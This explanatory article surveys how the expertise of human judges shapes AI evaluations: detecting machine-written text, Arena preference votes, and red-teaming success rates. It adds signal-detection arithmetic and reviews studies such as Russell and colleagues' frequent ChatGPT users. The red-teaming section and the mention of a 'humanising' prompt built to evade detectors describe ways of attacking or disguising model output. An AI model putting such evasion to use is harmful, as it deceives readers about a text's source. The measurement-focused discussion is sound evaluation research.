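# How judges' expertise affects human-judged evaluations of AI

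## Where does the judge enter the score of a human-judged evaluation?

A human-judged evaluation of an AI system is a test whose score comes from people's verdicts. A computer can mark a sum or check whether a program works, but many questions about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no answer key. Examples include whether a letter reads as though a person wrote it and which of two explanations would help a beginner more. Researchers and companies ask people such questions, count the answers and publish a number, often with the system's name but little about the people who judged it. A judge is anyone whose verdict goes into that number, whether as a reader, rater, annotator, interrogator or voter. The judge pool is the set of people from whom one evaluation draws its judges.

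In detection, judges decide whether a person or a machine produced something. A teacher does this when picking out essays that look like a chatbot's work, and so does the interrogator in a Turing test, who converses by text and then decides whether the partner was human.

Preference evaluation measures which output people like better. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the best-known example, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, says every major lab uses the resulting ranking.

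In red-teaming, people try to make a system do what its developer has forbidden. For example, a tester might try to get an airline's support chatbot to promise a refund that the airline does not give.

Changing the judges in a human-judged evaluation can change the score even when the system stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a simple model to show where judges affect the score. A voter on Arena can choose either answer, call a tie, or mark both as bad. In the model, the voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. If both answers fall below r, the voter rejects both. Otherwise, the voter picks the one with the higher perceived quality.

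The threshold r depends only on the voter. Perceived quality depends partly on the voter, through how closely they look, and partly on the answer and the task. "Both are bad" is an absolute verdict, made against the voter's own standard, so it changes with r, whereas "the left one is better" is a relative verdict that depends mainly on the gap between the two perceived qualities, q_a and q_b.

Even this model depends on the voter having a view to express. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions that assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's choices between answers. Some choices reflect a stable preference, some a weak one that the question helped to create, and some no preference at all. The mix varies with the task, the content and the annotator. A score depends on the system, the task and the people judging, so nobody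 can tell from the score alone how much of it is due to the system.

### Detection: skill and suspicion

Two rates describe how well a judge detects machine-made items. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-made items that the judge labels machine-made. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-made items that the judge labels machine-made. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge who labels every item machine-made has a TPR and an FPR of 100%.

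*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the number of labels a judge gets right overall reflects both how well the judge tells the two sources apart and how ready the judge is to give one answer over the other. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It assumes that each text gives the judge some impression of machine-likeness. Machine-made texts give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary within both kinds of text, and the two ranges overlap. The judge labels a text machine-made when the impression exceeds their cut-off.

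Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both come from the two rates, which the theory calls the hit rate (TPR) and the false-alarm rate (FPR):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the sources apart. The judge leans towards answering "machine" when c is negative and "human" when it is positive.

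Take two invented readers who each see 200 machine-made and 200 human-made reviews.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made reviews labelled machine-made (TPR) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Human-made reviews labelled machine-made (FPR) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 97 of 200 (48.5%) |
| Labels that are right | 80% | 73% |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 1.64 − (−0.04) = 1.68 |
| c | 0 | −0.80 |

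Reader A and Reader B are equally good at seeing the difference, but Reader B is quicker to give a positive answer. As a result, Reader B has the higher true positive rate (TPR), while Reader A has clearly higher overall accuracy.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is unaffected by the judge's leaning only if the impressions from both sources follow normal curves with the same spread, a condition that graded ratings can test but yes-or-no answers cannot. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so the counts need a small correction when, for example, a reader catches every machine-made text. One common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to each total number of trials.

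If the judge sees one human text and one machine text together and must say which is which, the judge doesn't need a cut-off. The share of right answers then measures sensitivity, as long as the judge doesn't favour one position. Guessing would get 50% right on average.

A low d′ can result from the text or the judge, and the value alone doesn't show which. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure of encoding, where the text holds no information about its source, from a failure of readout, where the text holds that information but the judge misses it. No judge, however skilled, could beat chance if encoding fails, but a different judge might do very well with the same text if only readout fails.

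### Preference: win rate and the Bradley–Terry model

A system's win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges choose it over its opponent. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) formally defines model B's win rate against model A as the probability that B's answer beats A's on a given prompt, averaged over the prompts and over the answers that each model might produce. The judges are not an explicit part of that average, but their preferences determine the probability that one answer beats another. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) accordingly defines win rate relative to a given distribution of preferences as well as a given opponent. A claim such as "Model B wins 60% of the time" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the opponent and the judges.

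With dozens of models, not every pair meets often enough to compare directly. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each system gets one score u, and the model sets the chance that system a beats system b at

P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Only the difference between two scores matters. Leaderboards commonly convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

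That paper's analysis counts a tie as half a win for each system and drops "both bad" votes, so the ranking rests only on relative verdicts. Arena describes its voters as ranging from AI enthusiasts and students to researchers, developers and everyday users. The basic model treats all their votes the same way, because its formula has one u per system and no term for the voter.

### Red-teaming: attack success rate

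The attack success rate can mean the share of red-team attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour or the share of red-teamers who obtain it, which are different numbers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress how much depends on what counts as one success. If a single attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, a person who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so the same chatbot can look robust or vulnerable depending only on how persistent the red-teamers are.

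People enter this score twice, because somebody must also decide whether the attack worked. That somebody has a TPR and an FPR as well, with "successful attack" in place of "machine-made text". If α is the true share of successes, the rate that an evaluation will report on average is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge leans towards calling attacks successful (TPR 90%, FPR 30%), so the reported success rate is 60%. On the second, the judge is stricter (TPR 76%, FPR 16%), so the reported rate is 46%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer.

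### What "expertise" can mean

The word "expert" can mean at least four things, so saying that experts make better judges is not enough. Suppose the task is to pick out machine-written posts on a forum for Welsh dairy farmers.

Four kinds of expertise can help a judge spot machine-written posts on a dairy farmers' forum. The first is LLM familiarity, which is how much the judge has used, or knows about, large language models. A programmer who talks to chatbots all day may recognise their habits of phrasing while knowing nothing about cows. The second is domain expertise, which is skill in the subject itself. Even a vet who has never opened a chatbot will notice that a post about udder infections recommends something no farmer would do. The third is practice at the judging task, which the forum's moderator has from sorting a thousand suspect posts and later finding out which were fake. The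 fourth is common ground with the people the machine is imitating. A farmer from the next valley knows how they grumble about milk prices, what they joke about and what they would never bother to explain. A vet from New Zealand would have the domain expertise but little of the common ground.

One person can have all four, and some of them probably go together in practice, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the result. They may also help with different tasks. Common ground seems most useful when a machine poses as a member of some group, and there is no obvious reason it would help anyone judge a proof.

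Evaluators often measure expertise by asking judges about it, which is easy but measures expertise poorly. Someone who answers "How often do you use chatbots?" with "daily" may use one only to fix spreadsheets and have read very little machine-written prose. "Often" also has no fixed meaning, and what counts as often changes as everyone else's use grows. Asking people how good they are is worse, since a reader who never learns which reviews were fake has no way of knowing. Judges may also be unable to explain what they do well. Zhao and colleagues note that an interrogator may weigh the right cues correctly without being able to describe that weighting. Qualifications and counts of past judgments are easier to check, but they cover only domain expertise and practice.

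### The same system with two different scores

A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experienced judges correctly label a system's texts and human texts 90% of the time, and that all other judges manage 52%, barely better than a coin. If a share s of the verdicts comes from experienced judges, the pool's accuracy is

s × 90% + (1 − s) × 52%.

If experienced judges correctly tell the system from a human 90% of the time and other judges do so 52% of the time, a panel with 10% experienced judges has an overall accuracy of 9 + 46.8 = 55.8%. With 50% experienced judges, it is 45 + 26 = 71%. The first result would probably be reported as showing that people can hardly tell the system from a human, and the second as showing that most people can, even though the system is the same in both cases.

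The comparison can even rank the systems in the wrong order. If a newer system is harder for everyone to detect, accuracy might fall to 80% for experienced judges and 50% for the rest. The pool that is half experienced would then score 65% on the newer system. Compared with the less experienced pool's 55.8% on the old system, this would make the newer system appear easier to detect, even though both kinds of judge find it harder.

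Preference scores also depend on the mix of judges. Suppose experienced judges choose model A over model B 70% of the time and other judges do so 40% of the time. A's win rate is then 43% if one judge in ten is experienced and 55% if half are. On the Elo scale, A moves from about 49 points behind B to about 35 points ahead.

Experience is a hidden variable in these examples. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data a model learns from, and the annotator's identity is one of its main cases. When a variable is hidden in this sense, the observed rate is an average over its values, weighted by how common each value is in the pool. The mixture formula above is that average for two values, experienced and inexperienced.

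A variable is hidden when the evaluators don't record it. Had they noted beside each verdict whether the judge was experienced, the same data would give 90% for experienced judges and 52% for the others in both pools. Without that note, 71% fits an even mix of the two groups as well as it fits a pool in which everyone is right 71% of the time. Statistical models that separate the judge's effect from the system's need some such record. The Arena votes analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* come without the voter's identity, and one person may have cast many of them. An older release, which Chen and colleagues use, includes a scrambled identifier based on the voter's network address. This identifier can link votes from the same address, but it contains no information about what the voter knows.

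Recruiting more judges does not make the score depend less on the pool they come from. With a hundred thousand judges, the first pool would still score 55.8%, with a very small margin of error.

Averaging d′ doesn't solve the problem either. If neither group leans towards one answer, the experienced judges have a d′ of 2.56 and the others 0.10, so the mean in the evenly split pool is 1.33. Calculating d′ from everyone's merged answers instead gives 1.11. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining data only from people with similar sensitivity and similar leanings, and these two groups differ greatly in sensitivity.

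Asking judges about their experience reveals part of the hidden gap between experienced and inexperienced judges. If three in ten judges in each group of the evenly split pool misclassified themselves, the self-declared experienced judges would score 78.6% and the rest 63.4%. The measured gap would be about 15 points instead of the true 38, and in a small study a gap that size could easily be mistaken for no effect.

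## Do people who use language models often recognise machine-written text better?

For several years, studies usually found that readers couldn't tell machine-written text from human-written text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to read five passages each and decide whether a person or a machine had written them. The passages were stories, local news and recipes. Workers who got texts by GPT-2, a model from 2019, were right 57.9% of the time. For workers who got texts by its successor, GPT-3, the figure was 49.9%, about the same as guessing.

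Those workers also tended to answer "human". The paper's precision and recall figures imply that they correctly identified about 36% of the GPT-3 texts and mislabelled about 35% of the human ones as machine-written, so d′ was close to 0 and c was about 0.4. Another 1,170 workers did a short training before judging the texts. Accuracy was about 55% after the best version of the training, which used three practice texts with the answers explained.

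*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) found much the same for texts in which people describe themselves, such as job applications and dating profiles. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reports that the study's 4,600 participants were 50–52% accurate across six experiments.

Clark and colleagues called their workers non-experts, and required them to live in the United States and have a good record on the site. One worker explained that AI usually "has terrible grammer". ChatGPT did not exist yet, so few of the workers can have read much machine-written prose.

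*M4* (2023) gave an early hint that experience might help. Its six annotators averaged 77% on Reddit posts. The researchers left out the best and the worst of them for a second round on research abstracts, and the rest averaged 72%. The task was harder for annotators who were not native English speakers and did not know ChatGPT's patterns, but six people are too few to separate the effects of these two factors.

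### Five frequent users and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for readers who are good at recognising machine-written text. They took 150 English non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic, and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. They divided the 300 articles into five batches of 60, each half human-written and half machine-written. Freelancers hired through Upwork read the articles one at a time, in random order and without the titles. The freelancers labelled each article as human-written or machine-written, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph, without being told which labels were wrong.

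Nine people judged the first batch of texts, half of which were written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of them never used LLMs, or used them only for things other than writing. On average, these four correctly identified 56.7% of the machine-written texts (the TPR) and mistook about 52% of the human-written texts for machine-written ones (the FPR, given as 51.7% in the paper's table and 52.5% in its text). The other five often used LLMs for writing, editing and similar work. They averaged a TPR of 92.7%, with an FPR of 4.0% according to the table or 3.3% according to the text. The five individual FPRs average 3.3%.

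Those averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.1 for the four and 3.2 for the five frequent users. Neither group strongly favoured one answer, so the frequent users did not do better simply by labelling more texts as machine-written. The four were nearly as confident as the five, at 4.03 compared with 4.39.

Only the five judges went on to the other batches. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the machine-made half of one, and for another, GPT-4o reworded its own articles sentence by sentence. OpenAI's o1-pro, which reasons at length before answering, wrote the machine-made half of the last two. For the final batch, a "humanising" prompt told it to avoid the giveaways that the five judges had listed. Each cell below gives the TPR, with the FPR in brackets, in per cent.

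| Source of the machine-made half | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80.0 (30.0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 100 (0) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
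| o1-pro | 96.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (10.0) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 96.7 (0) |
| o1-pro, humanised | 90.0 (23.3) | 86.7 (10.0) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| All 300 articles | 96.7 (6.7) | 88.0 (12.0) | 59.3 (2.0) | 97.3 (6.0) | 93.3 (1.3) | 99.3 (0) |

The majority vote was wrong on 1 of the 300 articles, a machine-written one that was labelled human-written. Of the automatic detectors that Russell and colleagues tried on the same articles, only the commercial product Pangram did as well.

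On average, the individual judges were less accurate than their majority vote. Judge 3 recognised 28 of the 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro and none of the humanised ones, having taken informality for a sign of a human writer. The vote remained accurate because it needs only three of the five judges to be right. Averaged over the judges, the TPR fell from 92.7% in the first batch to 79% on o1-pro and 74% on its humanised version. On the humanised articles, an evaluation that collected one such judge's verdict per article would report a TPR of 74%, compared with 100% for the vote.

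Judge 3, the weakest judge, was a copyeditor who used ChatGPT every day, so nobody could have predicted the weakness from a questionnaire about LLM familiarity.

### How the five were chosen

The paper's title makes a claim about people who often use ChatGPT for writing, but the evidence comes from only five of them, and Russell and colleagues did not pick those five at random.

The researchers began with five freelancers of mixed experience. One, who edited LLM-written text every day, scored almost perfectly, and the other four were labelled "non-experts". The researchers then recruited ten more people like the top scorer, all native English speakers with a background in editing or writing who often used LLMs and had edited their output. These ten took a trial of five articles, each of which at most two of the original five judges had got right. Those who got at least four right went on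 to the rest of the batch, and those who then reached 54 correct out of 60 counted as experts. Five of the ten passed the trial, and four of them qualified as experts.

These people counted as "experts" partly because they were good at the task, which weakens the claim somewhat. But at least four in ten of these frequent users were excellent. Someone who guesses gets four or five out of five about 19% of the time, so ten guessers would produce about two passes, and none of them would have a realistic chance of getting 54 out of 60. The five who failed the trial were also editors and writers who used LLMs a lot, but there is no full score for them. They might have scored 85% on the whole batch, or 55%.

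Selection also makes the first batch a poor guide to later performance, because the judges had to do well on those articles to be kept. Judge 3 only just qualified, with exactly 54. On the Claude batch, which wasn't used for selection, the average TPR stayed high at 94%, but the average FPR tripled to 10%. Most of the increase came from Judge 2, who had no experience with Claude, although three other judges without that experience did fine.

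Three of the four non-experts in the comparison group wrote, edited or taught English for a living, so skill with prose can't fully explain why the experts did better. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama daily, so heavy use can't fully explain it either. This pattern fits the idea that people learn to recognise machine-written prose by reading it closely, as an editor must, though the evidence about heavy use comes from only one person.

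The result also covers only polished non-fiction of several hundred words, from models that their makers have since replaced. On amateur stories from Reddit, the same four non-experts had a true positive rate of 62.5%, mostly by noticing superficial features such as capital letters and slang.

### Larger samples

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* Their 19 judges averaged 87.6% accuracy across nearly 9,000 items in nine languages. All were LLM researchers or practitioners, including six undergraduates who had spent a year or two on research into detecting machine text. Wang and colleagues left out lay readers because they wanted to know how well people can do at best. The study is therefore good further evidence that skilled judges exist, but it doesn't test whether familiarity with language models made them skilled.

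The 87.6% also can't be compared directly with Russell's figures, because most of Wang's judges saw a human text and a machine text together and picked the human one, which is easier than judging a single text. A judge who favours neither answer is expected to get Φ(d′/2) of single texts right and Φ(d′/√2) of pairs, where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a rate. A d′ of 2 therefore gives 84% on single texts and 92% on pairs. If 87.6% is treated as a score on pairs, it corresponds to a d′ of only about 1.6, half that of Russell's five judges.

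Accuracy also varied widely around the average. Five judges of Chinese question-and-answer posts scored between 99% and 100%. The one judge of Arabic dialect tweets, who saw single texts, scored 50.1%, and the one judge of Vietnamese Wikipedia pairs scored 50.7%. Expertise did not help when the texts were very short or when the models had trained on a lot of similar writing, as with Wikipedia.

The better tests of LLM familiarity measure it across a whole sample, without selecting participants for skill. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 Czech speakers, mostly students and graduates, who each judged 17 pairs of passages. The researchers predicted that people who work with AI more often would do better, but they found no significant effect among readers who learned the answer after each pair (p = .40) or among those who did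 not (p = .78). Readers who were not given the answers averaged 55.4% accuracy.

The study had enough participants to detect an effect of daily AI use in general as large as the difference between Russell's two groups. Participants rated their AI use on an eight-point scale from "never" to "every day". If each step has the same effect, then even at the upper end of the confidence intervals, going from "never" to "every day" would multiply the odds of a right answer by about 3.4. The odds differ by a factor of about 15 between Russell's two groups.

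The two studies measured different things. Milička and colleagues asked how often people work with AI, for any purpose, and used passages of about 100 words. Russell and colleagues looked for people who edit machine-written prose, and gave them articles six to eight times as long, which offered more chances to spot signs of machine writing.

Zhao and colleagues had the largest sample, 3,824 people who each judged one pair of short answers. Self-reported chatbot use made no difference to sensitivity when the machine-made answer came from GPT-4. With GPT-5, frequent users did better when asked to find the AI's answer, but not when asked to find the human's. This difference is odd, because finding one of the two answers also identifies the other. One positive result in four comparisons is weak support, though it was with the newer model.

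Spending time online in general doesn't seem to help people much in recognising machine-written text. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Milička and colleagues) linked accuracy to fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but found no link to how often people were online or on their phones.

A mixture like the ones in the previous section could reconcile these results. Suppose one daily user in ten is as good as Russell's five, who got 94% of the first batch right, and the other nine get 55%. Daily users would then average 59%. That four-point advantage is barely bigger than the margin of error on the average of Milička's no-answers group, about 3.4 points, so it would be hard to detect the experts by asking people how often they use language models. Nobody has shown that the proportion is one in ten, but a mixture of this kind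 seems more likely than either frequent users in general being able to recognise machine-written text or nobody being able to.

It is less clear whether the experts could still recognise text from the models of 2026, because the evidence is indirect. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, acting as judges, told human from AI prose with 94–95% accuracy. The much older GPT-4o was 55% accurate on a sample of 860 documents. Its near-chance score was therefore little evidence that the AI prose was indistinguishable from human writing. There may still be differences for a practised human reader to find, but Judge 3's performance collapsed on o1-pro, which shows that a method that works on one model can fail on the next.

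### Professionals who know the subject

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review, makes the broadest case that people cannot reliably detect AI output. Ramos screened 1,200 records and included 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, on text, images and voices. Seventeen of them, with 2,285 participants, reported no confidence that people beat chance, while six, with 916 participants, reported confidence that they do. Ramos counts only two of the 24 results on text as statistically above 50%. Neither Russell's study nor Wang's is among the 30.

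That count of two depends heavily on the method. Ramos calculates each confidence interval with the number of raters as the sample size, as though each person had given only one verdict. In one of the studies, two raters for a physical therapy programme recognised machine-written application statements with accuracies of 97% and 99%. Under Ramos's method, a result of 98% from two raters has an interval from about 33% to 100%, so it counts as no evidence against guessing. These two raters were plainly not guessing, though two people may be too few to support conclusions about raters in general.

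Many of the studies tested people on material from their own profession, so they bear on whether domain expertise helps. These are some of the results that Ramos lists:

| Judges | Number | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | 63 | Academic writing in the style of German theses | Right on 57% of machine-made and 64% of human texts |
| Psychologists and psychotherapists | 45 | Advice on mental health questions | Could not distinguish the sources |
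| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 20 | Full-length manuscripts in their field | 54% right |
| University English instructors | 20 | Translations from English into Arabic | Recognised 28% of machine translations |
| Medical school admissions readers | 17 | Personal statements | 56% right |
| Peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery | 8 | Research abstracts | Had difficulty distinguishing them |
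| Running coaches and recreational athletes | 6 | Half-marathon training plans | 67% right |
| Raters for a physical therapy programme | 2 | Application statements | 97% and 99% right |

*LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which the accuracy of human–computer interaction reviewers in recognising machine-written abstracts was not significantly above chance. They did no better than surgeons, although one might expect them to know chatbots better.

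These results are poor, but the lecturers did better than chance. Their two rates amount to a TPR of 57% and an FPR of 36%, which is a d′ of about 0.5, too low to justify accusing a student. The English instructors' 28% is a TPR without an FPR, so it doesn't show that they did worse than guessing. They may have wrongly believed that bad translations come from machines, or they may just have answered "human" most of the time.

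Domain expertise might not help judges much in recognising machine-written text. A surgeon can spot an abstract that gets the surgery wrong, but when the abstract is medically sound, the surgeon has only the prose to go on, and surgeons aren't trained to judge that. People also write abstracts and application statements to a formula, so the prose may offer few clues.

On this account, domain expertise should help where machines still make mistakes that a specialist can see, and there is some sign that it does. Ramos lists a study of radiology reports in which readers outside the speciality had the most trouble telling the sources apart, although the study had only five readers. Milička and colleagues describe another study, in which experienced teachers did slightly better than novices on good student essays but could not classify weak ones.

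The studies of professionals can't show how domain expertise and LLM familiarity combine. Ramos's table gives each group's occupation but not its experience with language models, so some of the surgeons may have drafted papers with ChatGPT every week. Russell's non-experts are a clearer case of domain expertise without LLM familiarity. They had writing jobs and scored near chance, but there were only three of them. For images, Ramos lists a study of 104 adults in which neither media work nor use of AI tools made a significant difference.

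### News readers who know about fake news

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report that familiarity with fake news also seemed to matter. Visitors to their website rated short news items on a sliding scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Across 2,318 judgments, ratings of human and machine items hardly differed (p = .38), and this held for all six models, from GPT-4o down to small models that anyone can download. But people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately, with a correlation of .35.

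The abstract calls this "domain expertise", which is a strong term for a self-rating. The rating also doesn't measure familiarity with LLMs. The questionnaire asked about familiarity with AI, but the paper gives no result for it.

A bigger problem is that about 98% of the items were machine-made. Someone who called every item machine-made would be right about 98% of the time, so accuracy depends mostly on the judge's criterion and very little on sensitivity. People who have read a lot about fake news may just distrust more of what they see. Loth and colleagues found a cluster of "Skeptics" who gave low ratings to everything, whatever its origin. Such people could account for the entire correlation of .35.

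If people saw the items in proportion to their share of the skewed set, only about 46 judgments were of human-written items, so the overall comparison could also miss a modest difference. The reported counts are inconsistent, because 1,054 participants judging a stated minimum of five items each should have produced at least 5,270 judgments. The models are also old, and include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The study is therefore weak evidence for either answer.

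### Accusations in book reviews

Outside experiments, people who suspect that a machine wrote a text usually don't find out whether they were right. Dibia studied this suspicion in 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected in early 2026. A language model scored how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book, and Dibia checked all the flagged reviews by hand.

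Thirty-eight reviews, or 4.4%, made the allegation strongly enough to count. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews), but that figure comes from three titles, one of which drew nine of the 13 accusations. The rate was below 6% in each of the other seven categories. Gardening had the second-highest rate, at 5.7%, with reviewers complaining of authors who did not seem to exist and photographs of the wrong plants.

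The data fit at least three explanations. People who buy books about ChatGPT may recognise its prose, which would match Russell's finding. More of these books may really be machine-written, since self-published titles attracted more suspicion and are common in the category. Or a book about AI may prompt disappointed readers to suspect that AI wrote it. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, against 4.4% for gardening, history and self-help.

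Dibia's design can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because it varies the books and includes no data about the readers. We also don't know which of the 78 books a machine wrote, so we can't calculate a TPR or FPR. A high rate of accusation could mean that readers are good at recognising machine-written text, or that they are quick to suspect it. Readers who enjoyed a machine-written book without noticing would not appear among the low-star reviews.

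Books published before ChatGPT offer a partial solution, because any accusation that ChatGPT wrote one must be false. Dibia found two such accusations, against books from 2018 and 2019. Calculating a false positive rate would require counting all the reviews that readers have written of pre-ChatGPT books since ChatGPT came out, and how many of those reviews claim that a machine wrote the book.

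## What do experienced judges notice, and can it be taught?

In the first batch run by Russell and colleagues, five of the nine readers labelled nearly everything correctly, so the articles must have contained enough information to reveal their source. The other four did little better than guessing. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of readout, because the information was in the text but these readers didn't pick it up. If it had been a failure of encoding, with no such information in the text, neither experience nor training could have helped.

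Zhao and colleagues tried to tell the two failures apart by measuring the information in the text separately from people's use of it.

### What the text gives away

Their texts came from the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to study how people reason about other minds. Each story describes a social situation such as a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and the test-taker explains in a few sentences what a character meant or did. The researchers took answers to eight stories from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5. They kept only correct answers, so that judges could not identify the machine by its faulty reasoning, and paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same story.

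Each participant judged one pair of answers, one from an AI and one from a human. Half had to find the AI's answer and half had to find the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also each judged pairs that contained its own answers. The table gives d′.

| Judge | Asked to find | Pairs with GPT-4 | Pairs with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People | The human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
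| The model that wrote the AI answers | The AI's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The model that wrote the AI answers | The human's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

These d′ values are compressed, so they can't be compared directly with those from other studies. The researchers calculated d′ for each pair and task from eight verdicts, four for each order of the answers, and then averaged the results. After the correction for rates of 0% and 100%, even eight correct verdicts out of eight give a d′ of only 2.56. The averages imply that people identified GPT-4's answer about 77% of the time and GPT-5's about 65% of the time. When they were asked to find the human answer instead, the figures were about 72% and 56%.

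Zhao and colleagues used a simple classifier to measure the information in the text. It takes the differences between the two answers on twelve features, including length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy. It then converts a weighted sum of these differences into a probability that the human answer came first. Its accuracy was 98.3% with GPT-4 and 92.5% with GPT-5.

GPT-5's answers were therefore harder to tell from human ones, but the text still contained most of the information needed to distinguish them. The classifier lost about 6 percentage points between the two models, while people lost about 12 in one task and 16 in the other. The classifier's 92.5% probably underestimates how distinguishable the answers are, since they may also differ in ways the twelve features miss.

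The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, though, because the researchers fitted the classifier's weights to pairs with known sources, whereas each person saw one pair and no solutions. The gap shows that people left information unused, but they might have learned to use it. The human answers in the two comparisons also came from different groups of writers, which may explain part of the change.

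### The outdated cue

GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and length was the most useful sign of whether a person or the model had written an answer. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many judges still treated length as a sign of AI and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which were now useful signs.

Zhao and colleagues measured this mismatch by fitting a second set of weights, which predicts the judges' choices instead of the true source. If e_i is the weight of feature i for predicting the source, and r_i is its weight for predicting the choices, then

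alignment = Σ e_i r_i / (√Σ e_i² × √Σ r_i²).

Alignment is 1 if the judges weigh the features in the same proportions as the classifier, 0 if the weights are unrelated, and −1 if the judges' weights are exactly opposite to the classifier's. Judges' alignment fell from 0.78 with GPT-4 to 0.62 with GPT-5 when the task was to find the AI's answer, and from 0.70 to 0.35 when the task was to find the human's answer.

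A negative alignment means that a judge relies on an informative feature but draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, when GPT-4 had to pick out the human answer, it tended to choose the longer one, which was usually its own. Its alignment was −0.76, and it was wrong more often than right.

Familiarity with chatbots mattered in only one of the four conditions, the one where people had to find GPT-5's answer. There, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at telling that answer apart from the others. They also relied less on length and gave weight to punctuation and typing errors.

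Frequent users may have noticed the change in how chatbots write and updated their cues, as the paper suggests, but the study did not follow anyone over time, so it can't show that they switched. Their better alignment isn't independent evidence of a switch, because it describes the same choices as their higher sensitivity. Experience helped only in finding the AI's answer, perhaps because the instruction affects what people look for. Frequent users know more than others about how chatbots write, but there's no reason they should know more about how people write.

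### The cues that readers name

Russell and colleagues asked readers to explain every verdict in writing, so their study shows which cues readers believed they were using. Experienced and inexperienced readers often drew different conclusions from the same feature.

| Feature | Inexperienced readers | Experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Took any "fancy" or rare word as a sign of AI | Looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant" |
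| Grammar | Expected people to write more correctly than AI | Expected small errors from people and near-perfect grammar from AI |
| Tone | Took a neutral tone as a sign of AI | Looked for relentless optimism, especially in a vague closing paragraph |

The inexperienced readers' cues help explain why they mislabelled about half of the human articles. Professional journalists often write in a neutral tone and use uncommon words, so a reader who treats these as signs of AI will suspect many human articles.

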